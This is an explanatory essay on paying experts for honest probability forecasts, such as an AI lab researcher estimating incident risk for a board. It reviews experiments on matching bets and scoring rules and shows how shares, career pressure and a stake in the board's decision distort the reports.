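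The price therefore shows that 20% of these traders believe the chance is above 20%. Their average belief could be just over 4%, if the buyers are barely above 20% and the sellers are all at zero. It could also be nearly 36%, if the buyers are certain of the event and the sellers are barely below 20%. Healy notes that other models support reading the price as a summary of the traders' information, so what the price means depends on how traders learn from one another. Even then, the price would not identify any one employee's belief. Workplace pressures and inside information also cause problems for markets inside companies. A bet on a catastrophe may pay out when money is no longer much use.

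### When people bet on themselves

A matching bet is meant to avoid these problems, but it still relies on the researcher choosing between the two options only by their chances of winning. That is doubtful for founders and staff, whose own work affects whether the event happens.

Suppose a founder believes she has a 60% chance of reaching her sales target. She may still prefer a bet on the target to a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, because she would rather win through her own efforts than by luck. If she therefore switches to the lottery only at 70%, the investor running the list will wrongly conclude that she believes her chance is 70%. She answered honestly on every row, but her choices reflected how she wanted to win as well as what she believed.

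Psychologists had found signs of this preference long before anyone measured its effect on reported probabilities. Benoît and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Heath and Tversky in which people estimated the chance that their answer to a question was right, then often chose to bet on that answer over a lottery with the same chance of winning. They did so in subjects they knew well, and in one experiment it cost them as much as 15% of their earnings. But overconfidence could also have caused the loss, because nobody knew what the participants really believed.

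Benoît and colleagues separated the two by replacing the lottery with a second bet on oneself. Their 610 students, recruited in Amsterdam and Munich, first tried to memorise ten strings of digits and learned how many they had got right. After seeing three sample questions from a logic quiz, the students stated their chance of finishing in the top half, then took the quiz. They could win a ticket with a 30% chance of €20. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to one of two versions of the matching bet.

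In the standard version, a student whose report was below the randomly drawn chance received a ticket that won €20 if a white ball came out of the bag. In the new version, the student also had to have succeeded in a randomly chosen round of the memory task, so the experimenters raised the ticket's chance of winning to compensate. For example, a student who had recalled six strings out of ten received a 50% ticket in place of a 30% one, because 60% of 50% is 30%. This kept the odds the same in both versions, but in the new one students could win only through their own performance, whatever they reported. The main analysis left out 74 students who had recalled fewer than three strings, because no ticket could make up the difference for them.

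On average, students in the standard version gave themselves a 64.2% chance of finishing in the top half, while those in the new version gave themselves 54.5%. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, the standard version inflated reports by 9.7 percentage points, or 18% relative to the new version's average.

In an unbiased group, beliefs about finishing in the top half should average 50%. An experimenter who used only the standard version would have concluded that the students were overconfident by 14.2 points, but 9.7 of those points, or 68%, came from something other than their beliefs. In the abstract published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, Benoît and colleagues give the figures as 18% and 68%. In their manuscript, they call 68% a minimum because students may also enjoy saying flattering things about themselves, and the new version doesn't remove that motive.

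The 18% figure is less certain than the existence of the gap, because it assumes that winning through the memory task is as satisfying as winning through the quiz. It also varies with the setting. When the same students estimated their chances of answering five individual questions correctly, the standard version raised the average report only from 51.5% to 54.2%. They answered 42.9% correctly, so most of their overconfidence there did not come from a preference for betting on themselves. Dividing every founder's probability by 1.18 would therefore be an unreliable correction.

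The investor can't solve the problem by asking founders to bet on failure either. In the experiment with written lists, some students bet on finishing in the top half and others on the bottom half. The average implied chance of finishing in the top half was between 66% and 68% in both groups. If students had liked any bet on their own performance, the second group would have held on to the bottom-half bet for longer and appeared less confident. Benoît and colleagues conclude that people dislike betting on their own failure about as much as they like betting on their success. Students with no such preferences would also produce similar averages, so this conclusion depends on the first experiment. If it is right, a safety engineer who would see an incident as her own failure will tend to understate its probability, whichever way the board words the bet.

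Switching to the binarized rule would not reduce the distortion from wanting to bet on oneself either. In Benoît and colleagues' model, the rule halves the distortion from wanting to make flattering statements, because a lie lowers the expected payoff by twice as much. But for respondents who want to bet on themselves, each extra point of reported probability also ties twice as much of the prize to their performance, so the two changes cancel out.

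### Separating beliefs from attitudes to unknown odds

A bet on oneself also differs from a lottery in that nobody knows its true odds, which economists call *ambiguity*. Many people avoid ambiguous bets, while others seek them out, and either attitude shifts the point at which a person switches to the lottery. In *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez (2024) measured beliefs without using known odds.

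One method looks for events that a person considers equally likely. Experimenters let each student choose between €100 if her score on a reasoning test was below some value and €100 if it was at or above that value, and adjusted the value until she was indifferent. If her attitude to ambiguity affects both bets equally, she must then believe that each event has a 50% chance. Splitting each half again gives events she considers 25% likely, and so on. The experimenters then used an ordinary matching bet on the same events. Any difference between the two resulting probabilities measures her attitude to ambiguity.

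The manuscript *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior (2022)* reports a first experiment with 58 students. The table groups events by the probability the students had assigned to them and shows the average matching bet for each group.

| Belief from equally likely events | Matching bet on own score | Matching bet on own rank |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 63.1% |
| 87.5% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

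The students underestimated themselves, but the matching bets hid this because the students liked betting on their own performance. Their actual average score was 55.4%. The matching bets implied that they expected 54.7%, while the equally likely events implied that they expected only 50.1%.

The distortion was largest for unlikely events, where the matching bet was more than two and a half times the belief. Benoît and colleagues' model instead inflates every belief by the same proportion and would turn 12.5% into less than 15%. One reason for the difference may be that people overvalue unlikely ambiguous bets in general, including those unrelated to themselves. With a distortion this large, a founder who thinks she has a one-in-eight chance of a huge success could easily report one in three.

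A second experiment, run online, gave some people an easy test and others a hard one. People were keener to bet on themselves than on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. For a score they believed they had a 50% chance of reaching, the average matching bet was 62% on the easy test and 55% on the hard one. The inflation therefore depends on the task as well as the person, so a correction estimated from one quiz may not suit another quiz, and is even less likely to suit a start-up.

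The two studies also conflict on a point that affects the method. If people prefer betting on success to betting on failure, a student will be indifferent between bets on "above this score" and "below this score" only when the higher range is less likely than the lower one. Her estimated belief will then be too high, so the students in the first experiment may have been even less confident than they appeared.

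### What to change when skill decides the event

For a founder's sales target, the safer design is therefore to make both bets depend on her own success, as Benoît and colleagues did. An investor could first give her 20 questions about her market and mark them. If she gets 15 right, a randomly chosen answer of hers has a 75% chance of being correct. In each row, she would then choose between two bets. The first would give her a ticket with a 30% chance of the prize if she reaches the target. The second would give her a ticket with a 40% chance if a draw at the row's stated odds succeeds and a randomly chosen answer of hers is correct. The higher chance makes up for the risk of a wrong answer, since 75% of 40% is 30%. Because the tickets would usually pay nothing, the prize would have to be about $333 to match the incentive of an ordinary $100 matching bet.

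The founder has to regard the quiz as a real test of her ability; otherwise, winning through it will feel like luck and the old preference will return. She must also trust the marking, and the extra steps give her more to misunderstand. If the investor needs a range of possible sales figures, equally likely events are a useful check. They require a quantity that can be divided, so they can't be used for a yes-or-no event such as whether the product launches by December. In either design, the investor should collect the answers privately. Benoît and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which people rated their own performance more highly when they had to announce the rating to others.

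A firm that surveys its staff could give half of them the standard matching bet and the other half the version with two bets on themselves. The difference between the two averages would estimate the group's average inflation, but not any one person's. The comparison needs many respondents, because individual reports in Benoît and colleagues' experiment varied so much that, with 20 people in each half, a gap of 10 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

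## Experiments on whether payment makes people report truthfully

The proofs behind scoring rules and matching bets show what a person with certain preferences should report, but not what real people will report. We can't use the researcher's report of 20% to check whether people report truthfully, because nobody else knows what she believes. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the probability. For example, she tells a student that a computer has a 2-in-10 chance of selecting a red urn, then asks how likely the computer is to select it. Anyone who understands the question should believe 20%, so a report of 35% misstates that belief by 15 percentage points.

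Economists call this an *induced belief*. Because the student already has the correct answer, a false report must come from confusion about the task or from the payment scheme. The student also has no career to protect, which matters when applying the results to experts.

### What students reported when they saw the payoffs

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized rule on 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the screen showed the chance that the computer had selected the red urn, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students reported that chance on a slider and could win $8 under the rule. All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but the five groups of about 60 received different amounts of further detail.

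- The *full information* group read a description of the rule and saw the chances of winning for every position of the slider. After each round, they also saw the chance they had earned.
- The *calculator* group had all of this and a tool that combined the two chances, one for each urn, into an overall chance of winning.
- The *description* group read how the rule worked but saw no figures. The computer would draw two random numbers. If the urn was red, a student won if her report was above the smaller number, and if it was blue, she won if her report was below the larger one.
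- The *no figures* group had only the assurance that accuracy was best, and could ask for the details after the experiment.
- The *feedback* group started with the same instructions as the no figures group, but saw the chance they had earned after each round.

The table shows how often students reported something other than the stated chance. The last two columns split the preceding column's false reports, excluding the few on the other side of 50% from the stated chance.

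| Group | False when the chance was 50% | False at other chances | Moved towards 50% | Moved towards 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No figures | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

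Across all the stated chances, 41.5% of reports were false in the full information group and 21.7% in the no figures group. Only 15% of the full information group reported correctly in all ten rounds, compared with half of the no figures group. The average false report in the full information group missed by about 17 points, which is too much to be a small slip of the slider.

The false reports in that group also tended towards 50% rather than away from it, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.058). Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved 29% of the way to 50% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. On that estimate, a group that knew the chance was 20% would report about 29% on average.

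### Why showing the payoffs made reports worse

If the researcher used the same screen for her forecast, she would see that moving the slider from 20% to 30% raises her chance of the prize after an incident from 36% to 51% and lowers it after a quiet year from 96% to 91%. The move lowers her overall chance only because she thinks a quiet year is four times as likely as an incident, and it does so by just one percentage point, which was worth 8 cents to the students. The screen makes the move look attractive because the possible gain is 15 points and the possible loss is 5.

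The temptation grows as the event becomes rarer. Someone who believes 1% but reports 11% raises her chance of winning from about 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it by just over one percentage point if it doesn't.

A student might take this trade because she can't combine the two chances, or because she prefers a decent chance of winning whichever urn comes up. The calculator was meant to separate these explanations. Danz and colleagues attribute about 38% of the full information group's false reports at chances other than 50% to the task itself, because students made these even without any figures. They attribute roughly 25% to difficulty in combining chances and the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. This split assumes that the calculator removed the difficulty, but it mainly helped students who scored well on a test of careful reasoning, so the 25% may be too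 low. Some students said afterwards that they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whatever happened. Students who disliked risk in a separate task were no more likely to misreport.

In a further experiment, Danz and colleagues had 162 participants choose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, without asking them about probability. The tickets had the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of being the one that counted, the best choice was the pair with a 36% chance of winning on red and 96% on blue. About 51% of participants chose a more balanced pair and 20% a more lopsided one, so at least seven in ten missed the best pair. When the red ticket's chance was 30%, the figures were 38% and 19%. The binarized rule depends on people seeing the best pair as the best. Participants weren't told which pair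 that was, and most didn't choose it, even without a slider or a question about beliefs to confuse them.

This explanation fits the feedback group less well. The group's false reports at chances other than 50% doubled as the students learned what their answers had earned, which supports the claim that payoff information causes misreporting. But most of the increase came from reports that moved away from 50%, possibly because students could see, after the likelier urn came up, that a more extreme report would have earned them a better chance. The direction of the misreporting is uncertain because the figures for the last two rounds are based on only about 120 reports.

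### When the answer takes some work

In the same experiment, the Pittsburgh students also had to work out probabilities from evidence, as experts do, though in a simpler task. They made two more guesses per round after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. Among students with full information, 33% of these guesses were more than 15 percentage points from the correct answer, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other groups. When the correct answer was well away from 50%, students with full information still reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those with no figures. The distortion therefore persists when people have to work out the probability, though it is smaller relative to their ordinary errors.

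Danz and colleagues also tested beliefs about personal ability, which are closer to a founder's forecast. They had 142 students in California add up numbers and then state their chances of ranking first to fourth in a group of four. When students saw no payoff figures, men gave themselves a 15-point higher chance of coming first than women who had performed equally well. When they saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

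An investor comparing two groups of founders could miss a real difference in confidence in the same way. But the evidence for this is weaker than the urn results. The standard errors of the two gaps were 5 and 6 points, so chance could plausibly explain the fall from 15 points to 4.

### Attempts to check the result

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, released by the Institute for Replication. They confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their work makes an error in the calculations less likely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

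Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to ask 140 participants at an October 2025 conference for five predictions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate, and to show half of them the details of the binarized rule. Only eight people took part, too few to confirm or contradict anything. Healy's failure to reproduce the effect of payoff information is therefore the more serious evidence against the effect, whose size outside Pittsburgh remains uncertain.

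*Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) appears to favour the binarized rule but is compatible with the Pittsburgh results. It repeated Hossain and Okui's comparison of the binarized and quadratic rules with 120 students in Melbourne. Hossain and Okui had shown both rules to every participant and dropped some of the least accurate answers. Erkal and colleagues randomly assigned half of the students to start with each rule, compared only the answers given under that first rule, and kept all of them. The students knew how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, could win about A$20 and had an on-screen payoff calculator.

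When the true chance was 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%, the average error was 10 points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule (p = 0.05). As the theory predicts, most of the difference came from students who disliked risk. Their average error was 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule, while the other students did about equally well under both.

But the students were not accurate under either rule. Correct reports would have been 32.5 points from 50% on average, while the actual reports were 24 points away under the binarized rule and 22 under the quadratic one. So the binarized rule can be better than the quadratic one and still pull reports towards 50% when people can see the payoffs. Danz and colleagues found that the quadratic rule has the same problem. In an online test with 60 students per group, 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw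 the rule's payoffs and 25.6% when they didn't.

### Paid questions against unpaid ones

Every group in the main Pittsburgh experiment could win $8, so comparing them shows the effect of explaining the payment, not of offering it. Testing whether payment helps at all requires a group whose earnings don't depend on its answers.

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, recruited 470 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They paid 155 of them a flat 20 cents per question. Another 157 faced the single-number form of the matching bet, which paid an average bonus of 24 cents per question, and 158 faced the binarized rule, which paid an average of 27 cents. The three groups were equally accurate on average about dice rolls and similar events. The flat-fee group took the least time, and participants found the matching bet the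 hardest to understand.

Although the average doesn't show it, less educated participants were more accurate when their pay depended on their answers. Payment also made more difference on questions without a calculable answer, such as whether West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy. Answers of exactly 50% were most common under the flat fee, less common under the matching bet, and least common under the binarized rule. An answer of 50% can be sincere, but it is also the easiest one to give without thinking. Under the binarized rule, answers other than 50% were also more likely to be on the correct side of it, which suggests that some people made an effort they would otherwise have avoided.

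Payoff information made answers of exactly 50% more common in Pittsburgh, whereas the binarized rule made them less common among these online workers. The comparisons differ because the Pittsburgh students who weren't shown the payoff figures could still win money for accuracy. They were also in a supervised laboratory, where there was probably less laziness for payment to reduce.

A later online study is less favourable to payment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the same two paid methods, the binarized rule and the matching bet, with unpaid questions. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort and made their answers less accurate, and the binarized rule reduced accuracy more than the matching bet did. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the research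 centre's blog, people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the matching bet but not under the binarized rule.

In both online studies, payment did not raise average accuracy when the correct answer was easy to find, but the results differ on whether it did harm. Burdea and Woon had enough participants to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. The stakes in their study were also tiny, and a larger bonus might produce more effort. But in Enke and colleagues' test in Nairobi, a bonus of a month's income had little effect on errors, which gives some reason to doubt that a larger bonus would make answers much more accurate.

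### Stating that honesty pays and leaving the formula optional

These results support what some experimenters already do, which is to tell participants that an honest report gives them the best chance of winning and provide the formula only to those who want it. In the Pittsburgh group that saw no figures, one student in 60 asked for the details. The assurance is also true for anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning the prize.

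Danz and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that used the binarized rule. About 70% had given participants some figures, and 62% had given two or more numerical examples, which show people exactly what they could gain by moving their reports towards 50%.

But if people report honestly only when they can't see the incentives, the incentives aren't making them honest. The students may have just followed an instruction from an experimenter they trusted. This makes Danz and colleagues uneasy about hiding the incentives, since economists pay participants so that the payment will guide their choices. A verbal description is a compromise because it let students work out the payoffs if they wanted to and produced false reports 24.5% of the time, close to the 21.7% with no figures.

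They also suggest asking for less precision in return for a stronger incentive. A board that would delay a release if the risk exceeded 30% could ask the researcher only whether the risk is above or below 30%, and pay her so that choosing the wrong side is clearly worse for her. The board would not learn her exact number, but it also doesn't learn that from slider reports that miss by 17 points.

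### Experts who have something to gain from a false number

The only thing the students could gain from a false report was a different gamble on the same $8. Benoît and colleagues point out that economists usually call a method incentive-compatible on the assumption that respondents care only about money. That assumption doesn't hold for experts whose reports can affect their careers.

A small change to the Pittsburgh experiment would show how much this matters. The experimenter could pay each student one extra cent for every point she took off her report. Under the binarized rule with an $8 prize, a six-point lie would cost her about 3 cents in expected winnings and earn her 6 cents, and it would be her most profitable choice. Some students would probably stay honest anyway. The number who did would be better evidence of how laboratory staff might behave than the error rates of students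 with no reason to lie.

In *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue studied people who had a reason to misreport. They asked participants in a giving experiment how generous other participants had been. Without payment for accuracy, those who had given nothing reported that giving was rare, which made their own behaviour look normal. A simple incentive for accuracy did not reduce this bias. These participants may have shaded their reports, but they may also have sincerely believed that few others gave and decided not to give for that reason. A different payment scheme might also work better.

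Evidence on professionals is more indirect. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave students, private investors and professional investors four standard tasks that measure willingness to take risks, and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid versions. Professional investors therefore seem to take such tasks seriously without payment. But the tasks measured preferences, which have no correct answer, and the investors had no obvious reason to misstate them.

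The harm from displaying payoffs probably carries over to experts. In Pittsburgh, students who did well on the reasoning test were no less likely to misreport when they saw the figures, unless they also had the calculator. AI researchers work with probabilities every day and may do better than students, but a board risks little by leaving the payoff table off the screen.

The group without figures reported honestly, but that is a less reliable guide to what the researcher would do. Those students could see the truthful answer and had no reason to prefer another, so it was enough to assure them that the truth gave them the best chance of the prize. The researcher can believe the same assurance and still write 5%, because her manager's approval is worth more to her than a slightly better chance of the prize. If she doesn't know the formula, she may report truthfully because she imagines a large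 penalty for shading, but if she asks for it, she will learn how small the penalty is.

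## How equity, jobs and reputation distort a paid forecast

Unlike the students in the urn experiments, the researcher who believes there is a 20% chance of an incident owns shares in the firm, has a manager who will read her answer, and has views about what the board should do with it. Each of these can change which probability it is in her interest to report, and simple formulas show by how much.

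### Shares turn a forecast into insurance

Suppose the researcher's shares are her only outside stake and nobody at work will ever see her report. The board pays her by the quadratic rule with a stake of K dollars. If she raises her report slightly from r, her payment after an incident grows in proportion to 1 − r, and her payment after a quiet year shrinks in proportion to r. Let m₁ be the value to her of an extra dollar after an incident, and m₀ its value after a quiet year. Her best report is the one at which the possible gain and loss balance, once she has weighted each by its probability and by the value of a dollar:

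p·m₁·(1 − r) = (1 − p)·m₀·r

Solving for r gives

r = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

If a dollar is worth the same to her with or without an incident, the m terms cancel and she reports her belief. If it is worth twice as much after an incident, her best report is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%.

With a $100 stake, moving her forecast from 20% to 33% cuts her payment after a quiet year from $96 to about $89 and raises her payment after an incident from $36 to about $56. In effect, she pays a $7 premium for $20 of insurance. She expects to lose $1.78, but the extra money comes when she needs it most.

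A dollar could easily be worth that much more. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth. On that assumption, a researcher with $200,000 in savings and $200,000 in shares would value a dollar twice as highly if an incident made the shares worthless. If the shares lost only 30% of their value, her best report would be 22.7%. The distortion is proportionally larger for rare events, because the formula multiplies the odds by m₁/m₀. A ratio of two turns a belief of 1% into a report of almost 2%.

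The stake K does not appear in the formula, so paying more does not help, at least while the payment is small compared with her wealth. Changing the scoring rule does not help either. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive the same balance for every proper scoring rule.

Smaller payments don't remove this distortion. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that an organiser can ignore people's attitudes to risk if the payments are small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that this holds only if the expert's fortune, apart from the payments, doesn't depend on the event. With a $1 stake, the researcher's best report would still be 33%.

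### Why lottery payments do not remove the problem

The binarized rule removes the effect of risk aversion only if its $100 prize is worth the same to the researcher whatever happens. If her shares make the prize worth twice as much to her after an incident, she will accept a lower overall chance of winning in return for a better chance after an incident. The same formula again gives a report of 33%.

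The matching bet fails in the same way. If the $100 prize is worth 2 to her after an incident and 1 after a quiet year, the bet on an incident is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A lottery with a chance q of winning can pay out in either case, so it is worth q × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.2q. The two are equal when q is one third, so she switches to the lottery at 33%. If she is offered a bet on a quiet year instead, she switches at 67%, which again wrongly implies that she puts the chance of an incident at 33%.

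In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Kadane and Winkler compared lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, and found that outside stakes can distort all three for anyone who isn't risk-neutral. With lotteries, such a person reports their true belief only under what Kadane and Winkler call the no-stakes condition. Armantier and Treich note that lottery payments would work in theory if the outside stakes also paid out in lottery tickets, but a board can't convert employees' shares that way.

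The board could undo the distortion if it knew the ratio m₁/m₀. A report of 33% means odds of one to two, and halving them gives one to four, or 20%. But to work out the ratio, the board would need to know about her savings, her mortgage, her partner's income and how easily she could find another job.

More questions of the same kind would not reveal it. Her choices between small bets depend only on each outcome's probability multiplied by how much she would value a dollar if it happened. Someone who thinks an incident has a 20% chance and would value a dollar twice as much after one makes the same choices as someone who thinks the chance is 33% and would value a dollar equally either way. Karni and Safra proved a general version of this in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1995). Armantier and Treich summarise the result as showing that methods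 relying on people's willingness to trade money between outcomes can't recover beliefs when the organiser can't observe the stakes, even if the organiser knows the person's attitude to risk and can run several experiments.

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes two ways around the problem. The first infers the person's outside stakes from her choices before asking about probabilities. The second assumes a ceiling on how much any sum of money can be worth to her, so that a large enough prize would bring her close to it whatever had happened to her shares. For an employee with a few hundred thousand dollars in shares, that prize would probably have to be far larger than any board would pay for a forecast.

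### How much people hedge in practice

Armantier and Treich tested the insurance motive on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Participants chose from a table of payments for events such as two ten-sided dice adding up to a given total. The payments were based on the quadratic rule and went up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9). Some participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. A bonus makes an extra franc less valuable when the event happens, so the formula predicts lower reported probabilities.

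Participants hedged in the direction the theory predicts, but by less than it predicts. Their reports fell when they had a bonus, and fell further when it was larger. Without a bonus, they overstated probabilities below about 48% and understated those above it. That threshold fell to about 43% with the small bonus and 39% with the large one. Risk-averse participants who hedged fully would have had a threshold of 25% with the small bonus, and would have understated every probability with the large one.

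The bonus had its clearest effect on reports about likely events and little visible effect on reports about the least likely ones. When a board asks about rare incidents, the researcher is better off after a year without one, which is the likely outcome. Her position therefore resembles that of a participant with a bonus on an event that has an 80% chance.

Two other groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, receiving double the bet in one group and four times the bet in the other. In theory, such bets can make a report independent of the forecaster's belief. Suppose the researcher can buy tickets for 10 cents that pay $1 after an incident. Each ticket makes an extra dollar after an incident slightly less valuable to her, so she buys until the next one isn't worth its price. At that point p·m₁ × 90 equals (1 − p)·m₀ × 10, and the formula gives a report of exactly 10%. A colleague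 who believes 40% buys more tickets and also reports 10%, so the board learns only the ticket price, which it could have looked up.

In Burkina Faso, however, participants' reports were only slightly flatter over the middle of the range, and participants placed some money even on unlikely events. But those who bet more on an event also tended to distort their reports about it more. A board that lets staff trade the firm's shares gives them a similar opportunity to bet on what they forecast.

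For these reasons, Armantier and Treich suggest considering unpaid questions when people have outside stakes. Another group in their experiment received a flat fee and answered as if the payments were real. This group's reports were closer to the true probabilities on average but noisier. Removing the payment prevents experts from using it as insurance, but also means it can't offset pressure from a manager.

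### What it costs to outbid a manager

Now suppose the researcher has no shares, but her manager will read her report and prefers a low number. Let b be the career value she would lose by moving her report from 0% to 100%, so that each percentage point costs her b/100. Her expected payment from the quadratic rule, less the career cost, is

K[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] − b·r.

Raising r stops being worthwhile when 2K(p − r) = b, so her best report is

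r = p − b/(2K).

If b is $200, each percentage point in her report loses her goodwill worth $2. With a stake of $1,000, she lowers her report from 20% to 10%, giving up $10 in expected payment to keep $20 worth of goodwill. A head of a safety team who wanted a high number as badly would report 30%.

Unlike the distortion from the insurance motive, this one shrinks as the stake grows. To keep it to two points, the board needs to set the stake at $5,000. The employee would then expect to earn about $4,200, or 84% of the stake, for answering one question, so asking 100 employees would cost about $420,000.

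Two dollars a point is a low figure for a career stake. If each point lowers her chance of a promotion worth $50,000 by a tenth of a percentage point, it costs her $50 on average. If the promotion and the share grants that come with it are worth $200,000, each point costs her $200. The table shows the effect of these amounts.

| Career cost per point | Report with a $1,000 stake | Stake needed to limit shading to two points | Expected payment per person at that stake |
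|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 18.5% | $750 | $630 |
| $2 | 10% | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| $50 | 0% | $125,000 | $105,000 |
| $200 | 0% | $500,000 | $420,000 |

With a $1,000 stake, a career cost of $4 a point is enough to bring her report down to zero. The board can't save money by paying only one randomly chosen employee in ten, because a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 stake is worth the same to her as a certain $500 stake.

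Larger stakes also make risk aversion matter more for many people. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, raising the maximum to slightly above a graduate's monthly starting salary, reports moved further towards 50%. In theory, a binarized rule with a larger prize should avoid this.

The formula assumes that employees place no value on honesty itself. Many people dislike lying, which works like an extra stake that the board doesn't have to pay for. The table is therefore a better guide to how much temptation a payment can offset than to what employees would write. Reducing b, for example by making reports anonymous, would be far cheaper than raising K.

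### Analysts whose employers reward optimism

Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage houses, are a rare group whose forecasts and job moves are both on record. Their employers benefit from high forecasts, which help to sell shares and win business from the companies concerned. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) used the forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 to study which analysts moved to more or less prestigious houses.

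Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among analysts of similar accuracy, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

These percentages are relative. If an ordinary analyst had a 2% chance of moving up in a given year, an optimistic one would have a 3.8% chance. If the move were worth $100,000, a year of optimism would add about $1,800 to the analyst's expected career gains. To outweigh that incentive, a payment for accuracy would have to shrink by more than that amount when the analyst was optimistic.

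The rewards also varied with the employer's interests. When an analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares (organised their sale to investors), accuracy protected the analyst less against a move down, and optimism protected them more. Accuracy also mattered less to analysts' careers during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the decade before, and there is slightly weaker evidence that optimism mattered more.

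Hong and Kubik did not observe pay, and their results don't show that analysts knowingly shaded their forecasts. The data would look the same if brokerage houses promoted sincerely optimistic people. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* comes closer to separating deliberate bias from sincere optimism, because it compares forecasts by the same people. Analysts who covered banks made relatively optimistic first forecasts of the year, and relatively pessimistic last ones, for banks that might employ them, but not for banks that were unlikely to. Sincere optimism would not normally depend on who might offer the analyst a job, or turn into pessimism just before a bank announced its results. The more biased analysts were also more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

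Forecasters can also gain access to information by biasing their forecasts. Ke and Yu (2006) found patterns consistent with analysts biasing forecasts to please a company's management and get better access to its information. The results held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business. An employee who depends on a manager for access to incident logs could face the same choice. Shading her forecast would make it less honest, but it might preserve the access that keeps her private belief well informed.

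### When the board acts on the report

The researcher may care more about the board's decision than about her career. Suppose the board will delay a release if she reports more than 30%, and she would give up $50 to get the delay. With a $1,000 stake, reporting just over 30% when she believes 20% costs her $10, so she exaggerates. Anyone who valued the delay equally and believed a figure between about 8% and 30% would also exaggerate, while someone who believed 60% would have no reason to lie. The board would see a cluster of reports just above its threshold.

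A larger stake narrows the range of beliefs that people misreport. With a $5,000 stake, only people whose true estimate is between 20% and 30% would gain by exaggerating. But no stake removes the problem, because someone whose true estimate is 29.9% can cross the threshold at almost no cost.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes cancelling the expert's interest in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall if it is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor hires it, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can pay him by an ordinary scoring rule and deduct whatever he gains from her decision. This leaves him with only the scoring-rule payment, so honesty is again his best choice.

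The board would deduct $50 from the researcher's payment if it delayed the release, cancelling out the $50 the delay would be worth to her. Boutilier proves that, when the board makes the decision that is best for it given the report, every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal must be a proper scoring rule minus what the resulting decision is worth to the expert.

Instead of announcing its threshold in advance, the board can promise to deduct from her payment whatever she gains from its decision. But she may prefer to stay silent and hope for a delay, so the board also has to persuade her to take part. It could do this by paying her an extra $50 in every case. After the deduction, she would keep the extra money only if the release went ahead.

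It is hard to know what to deduct, because the board needs to know what each decision is worth to her under each outcome. With two decisions and two outcomes, that means four amounts. The board can't simply ask her, because she gains by understating how much she wants a delay if the board deducts its value, and by exaggerating it if the board compensates her for a release. If she wants the delay because she fears that people will be hurt, she may not have a price the board could afford.

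Boutilier also shows that if the board knows each of these amounts only to within a range δ dollars wide, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the board always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle. If the board deducts $40 for a delay worth $50 to her, she still gains $10 from crossing the threshold. With a $1,000 stake, that is enough to make her exaggerate if her belief is between 20% and 30%.

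These errors do less damage than they seem to, because they cluster around the threshold, where the board is almost indifferent between its options. Boutilier therefore suggests a scoring rule that penalises small lies most heavily near the threshold and less heavily where a lie would not change the decision.

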